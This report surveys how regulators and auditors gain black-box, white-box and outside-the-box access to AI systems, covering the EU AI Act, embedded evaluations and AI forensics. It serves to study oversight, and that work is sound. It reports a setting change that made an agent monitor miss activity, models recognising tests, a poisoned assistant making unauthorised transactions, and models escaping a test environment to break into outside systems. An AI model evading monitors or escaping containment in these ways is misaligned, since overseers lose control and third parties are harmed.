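The FDA relies more on a device's behaviour. A company usually has to show how its device performs on patients whose data was not used in training, with separate results for groups such as women and older people. Under draft guidance from January 2025, the company would also submit an outline of the model, the sources of its data and how experts decided on the correct answers. A company can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned updates, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the triage company could retrain its model every year and release each version that passed the tests without applying again.

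| Rules | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence about design and development |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, aircraft | Tests before and after the network moves to aircraft hardware | Operating conditions, data, training choices, explanations for users |
| ISO/PAS 8800, cars | Tests of the component and the car, monitoring in use | Safety requirements, dataset requirements, analysis of errors |
| UL 4600, driverless vehicles | Tests and driving records that support the safety case | Hazards, development process, independent assessment |
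| FDA, medical devices | Performance on new patients and in subgroups | Outline of the model, data sources, plan for changes |

Most of the evidence in the right-hand column is about how people built the product, which an assessor learns through outside-the-box access. A company could provide nearly all of it without anyone knowing what the network had learned. The rules are therefore based on the assumption that careful development tends to produce safe products.

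Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) rely on the same assumption in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They designed an assessment that covers both how an organisation built a system and how well the system works, and tried it on two real systems, one of which allocates housing assistance. They call the assumption widely accepted but did not test it. The assumption is reasonable for finding gaps, such as a group missing from the data. But evidence about development can't show how often a system fails, and neither can full code coverage.

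### Source code under the EU's AI Act

A regulator may also want evidence that a company has not offered. Article 74 of the AI Act gives the national authorities that supervise products on the market full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system, as far as their work requires. Article 74(13) sets stricter terms for source code. The authority must give reasons for its request and meet both of these conditions:

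1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
2. It has exhausted the tests, audits and checks that rely on the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

This order protects trade secrets and saves work where tests can answer the question. It works less well when the tests are misleading. In a case like Volkswagen's, an authority with suspicious results from the road could easily argue that ordinary testing was insufficient, but one that had run only the official laboratory test would have passing results and no obvious grounds for a request.

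Source code may also be the wrong thing to request, because a network's behaviour depends on its weights. Article 74(13) mentions only source code, whereas Annex VII of the Act lets notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems, see a trained model and its parameters if other means have failed. A provider could therefore argue that Article 74(13) does not cover weights. The authority might answer that the EU's general rules on product checks already give it access to embedded software where necessary.

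The paragraph became applicable on 2 August 2026, but authorities can't yet make much use of it. Its first condition refers to the requirements they would check the code against, and the Digital Omnibus postponed those until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission instead oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92, it can request access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs send queries, or through other means, including source code. The EU's code of practice for these models also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what this means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

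### The argument for more than black-box access

The best-known argument for deeper access comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside audits of the leading private models had mostly consisted of sending queries and reading the answers. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much closer scrutiny. Besides the gradient searches described earlier, they give several reasons:

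- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on a small number of examples can bring back harmful abilities that a developer's safety training had suppressed. An auditor who can retrain a model can therefore check whether an ability is gone or only hidden.
- **Latent-space attacks.** An auditor can alter a model's activations directly until it misbehaves. This is easier than searching for a harmful prompt, because activations can change smoothly while text changes a whole token at a time.
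- **Separate components.** A chatbot may refuse a request because the model declined or because a filter blocked the question. An auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell which, and so can't tell what would happen if someone got around the filter.
- **Interpretability.** An auditor can look for information inside the model that could lead to unwanted behaviour.

Their example for the last point is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said she was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of unbiased answers. In practice, a classifier would nearly always succeed, because a model has to represent what the user said in order to answer sensibly. As with the probe that found a patient's sex, the classifier's success wouldn't show whether the model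 used the information. Latent-space attacks share a weakness with activation patching, because both may create activations that no real prompt could produce.

Outside-the-box access, meaning access to information about how a system was developed and tested, saves an auditor work and helps her find problems. An auditor with the developer's code can reuse fine-tuning settings that may have taken weeks to find. She can see from internal test results which problems the developer has already looked for. If she knows that a narrow group of people supplied the human feedback for training, she can test for the biases that group is likely to have. She can also find problems in the training data itself. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets.

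Experiments since 2024 leave the case for outside-the-box access and fine-tuning stronger than the case for interpretability tools. In AuditBench, automated queries beat every internal tool. In a separate experiment, auditors of small clinical networks gained no measurable benefit from access to the weights. Neither experiment gave auditors the training data or let them fine-tune the model. Training data did help the successful teams in the 2025 auditing game.

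*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of system, and show how the system would behave in practice. Queries are less reliable for showing this if the model can recognise a test, which is why Apollo Research (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, wants evaluators to have white-box access too. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access could be the minimum for every audit but may not be enough for a dangerous system.

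### Security, trade secrets and clean rooms

Developers object that deeper access could leak their work. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US agency NTIA, lists risks to trade secrets, security controls and the privacy of people in the data, as well as legal liability for researchers. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google made the stronger objection that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues, who report this claim, call it unsubstantiated.

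Developers could let auditors use a model's internals without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest an API through which an auditor runs her own programs on the developer's computers and receives only the results. She could write and test the programs on a mock model first. But the results can still reveal the internals. For example, an auditor who receives the product of the weights and activations may be able to reconstruct the weights. Somebody would therefore have to settle disputes about which requests are safe.

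Another solution is for assessors to work on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to nuclear facilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from business. Companies planning a merger share sensitive information in a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space that records all access and lets no information out. In patent cases, experts read source code on the owner's secured computers and can't take copies. The guarded room where experts studied Toyota's throttle software worked much the same way.

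These measures protect weights better than ideas, because an assessor can't forget what she has learned. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators inside a company may overhear things outside their assignment. They suggest separating evaluators from unrelated work and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. The developer's own employees can often move straight to a rival, so an evaluator under such limits could pose less risk than they do.

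Test questions may also be kept secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model on them. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of what it called double-blind evaluations, which test private models inside cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). This makes a benchmark score easier to trust, but a benchmark is still a black-box test.

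### From auditing models to auditing companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) extends the argument from models to the companies that build them. A model can cause harm even if nobody outside the company has used it, such as when thieves steal it or it misbehaves while doing the company's own research. The framework therefore covers security, internal use and how executives make safety decisions. It also treats an audit's findings as valid only while their assumptions hold, because an update can make the findings misleading within days.

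The framework has four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it for all frontier developers, meaning those with models no more than about a year behind the most capable. They recommend that the leading companies aim in the near term for level 2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no audit can currently rule out that a developer has hidden something important.

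Illinois's SB 315, adopted in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits will check whether companies comply with the law, which is narrower than checking whether their models are safe.

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, proposed embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work. The evaluators can use internal systems, read documents and talk to staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already tried this at Anthropic in March, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's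 AI agents.

The METR evaluator found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Querying the model or examining its weights would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

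GovAI's proposal includes continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every three months, and a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information. Under the proposal, evaluators should say whether a redaction affects their conclusions, and should take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, if that fails, to the government. Charnock and colleagues also mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would see mainly the reports that companies were happy to release.

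### The terms of access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on it.

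OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, as Charnock and colleagues note.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement on most of the evidence. In an earlier exercise with four companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), redactions mostly made no difference to the conclusions.

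Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

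### METR's verdict on Anthropic's models

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on the dangers of using AI to automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the redacted assessment, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

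Both findings can be true, because a model should cross an early-warning threshold before it becomes dangerous. In an assurance case, "the models are safe now" and "the company will notice before they stop being safe" would be separate claims. METR's review supports the first much better than the second, because a threshold gives little warning if it is unclear whether a model has crossed it.

### Access and evidence

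Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) responds to the companies' promises of access by examining how to make the results useful. Several cases described earlier support the warning in its title. NASA's engineers had Toyota's source code but misunderstood the hardware that ran it. The AI auditor in AuditBench sometimes did worse with an internal tool than without one. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and produce no evidence for or against a particular safety claim.

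Checking is difficult partly because companies rarely make standardised statements about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and because no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to. An accountant can compare a company's stated income with its bank records, but an AI evaluator often has neither a precise statement to check nor an agreed way to check it.

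This is a good reason to decide what would count as evidence before the evaluators arrive, but not to refuse them access. For the triage model, the company could commit to a maximum of 12 misses in the next 1,500 urgent patients and let an outsider count them. Without access, some important evidence never reaches outsiders. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified these events.

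### What investigators can recover after an incident

An investigator has a harder task than an auditor, because she has to explain one past event and the evidence may already be gone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, set out what she can establish at each level of access. In their invented example, a financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers customers towards a fraudulent product, and then it makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

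| Investigator | Evidence available | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, black-box | Outputs, timing, reported version of the model | The assistant behaved harmfully and systematically, but the cause is unclear | Low |
| Advice firm, grey-box | Logs, prompts, stored documents, records of the assistant's actions | The suspect stored document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
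| Model provider, white-box | Weights, training data and training settings | The behaviour is linked to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data | High |

A regulator investigating an incident may be able to query the model, but if the provider has updated it since, she can't confirm that she is testing the version that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable record that ties each output to the exact model, settings and stored documents that produced it. The record could include a checksum of the weights. Even the right version may give different answers to the same prompt, because many models generate text partly at random.

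Evidence disappears at different speeds. The system may overwrite the model's activations before the next request. The full text that the model received, including any documents the system added, is usually lost unless somebody logged it. Logs and stored documents last longer, although the documents may change. Weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of what caused a harm, but they usually belong to the provider, so the customer or firm that first notices the harm is often the least able to explain it.

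The provider's "high" confidence calls for some caution. Methods for tracing behaviour to particular training examples are approximate, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat their results as indications, not proof. The provider also has an interest in the answer, because it might prefer to blame the firm's documents. Nobody else in the example can check its analysis of the weights. The scheme has not been tested on a collection of real investigations.

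On-site access can fall far short of white-box access. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators had to ask for a fuller set of transcripts, and that they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

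Better logs would help at every level of access. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace risky situations. This requirement has been postponed to December 2027 or later, and until it applies, the Act lets companies decide how much their high-risk systems record.
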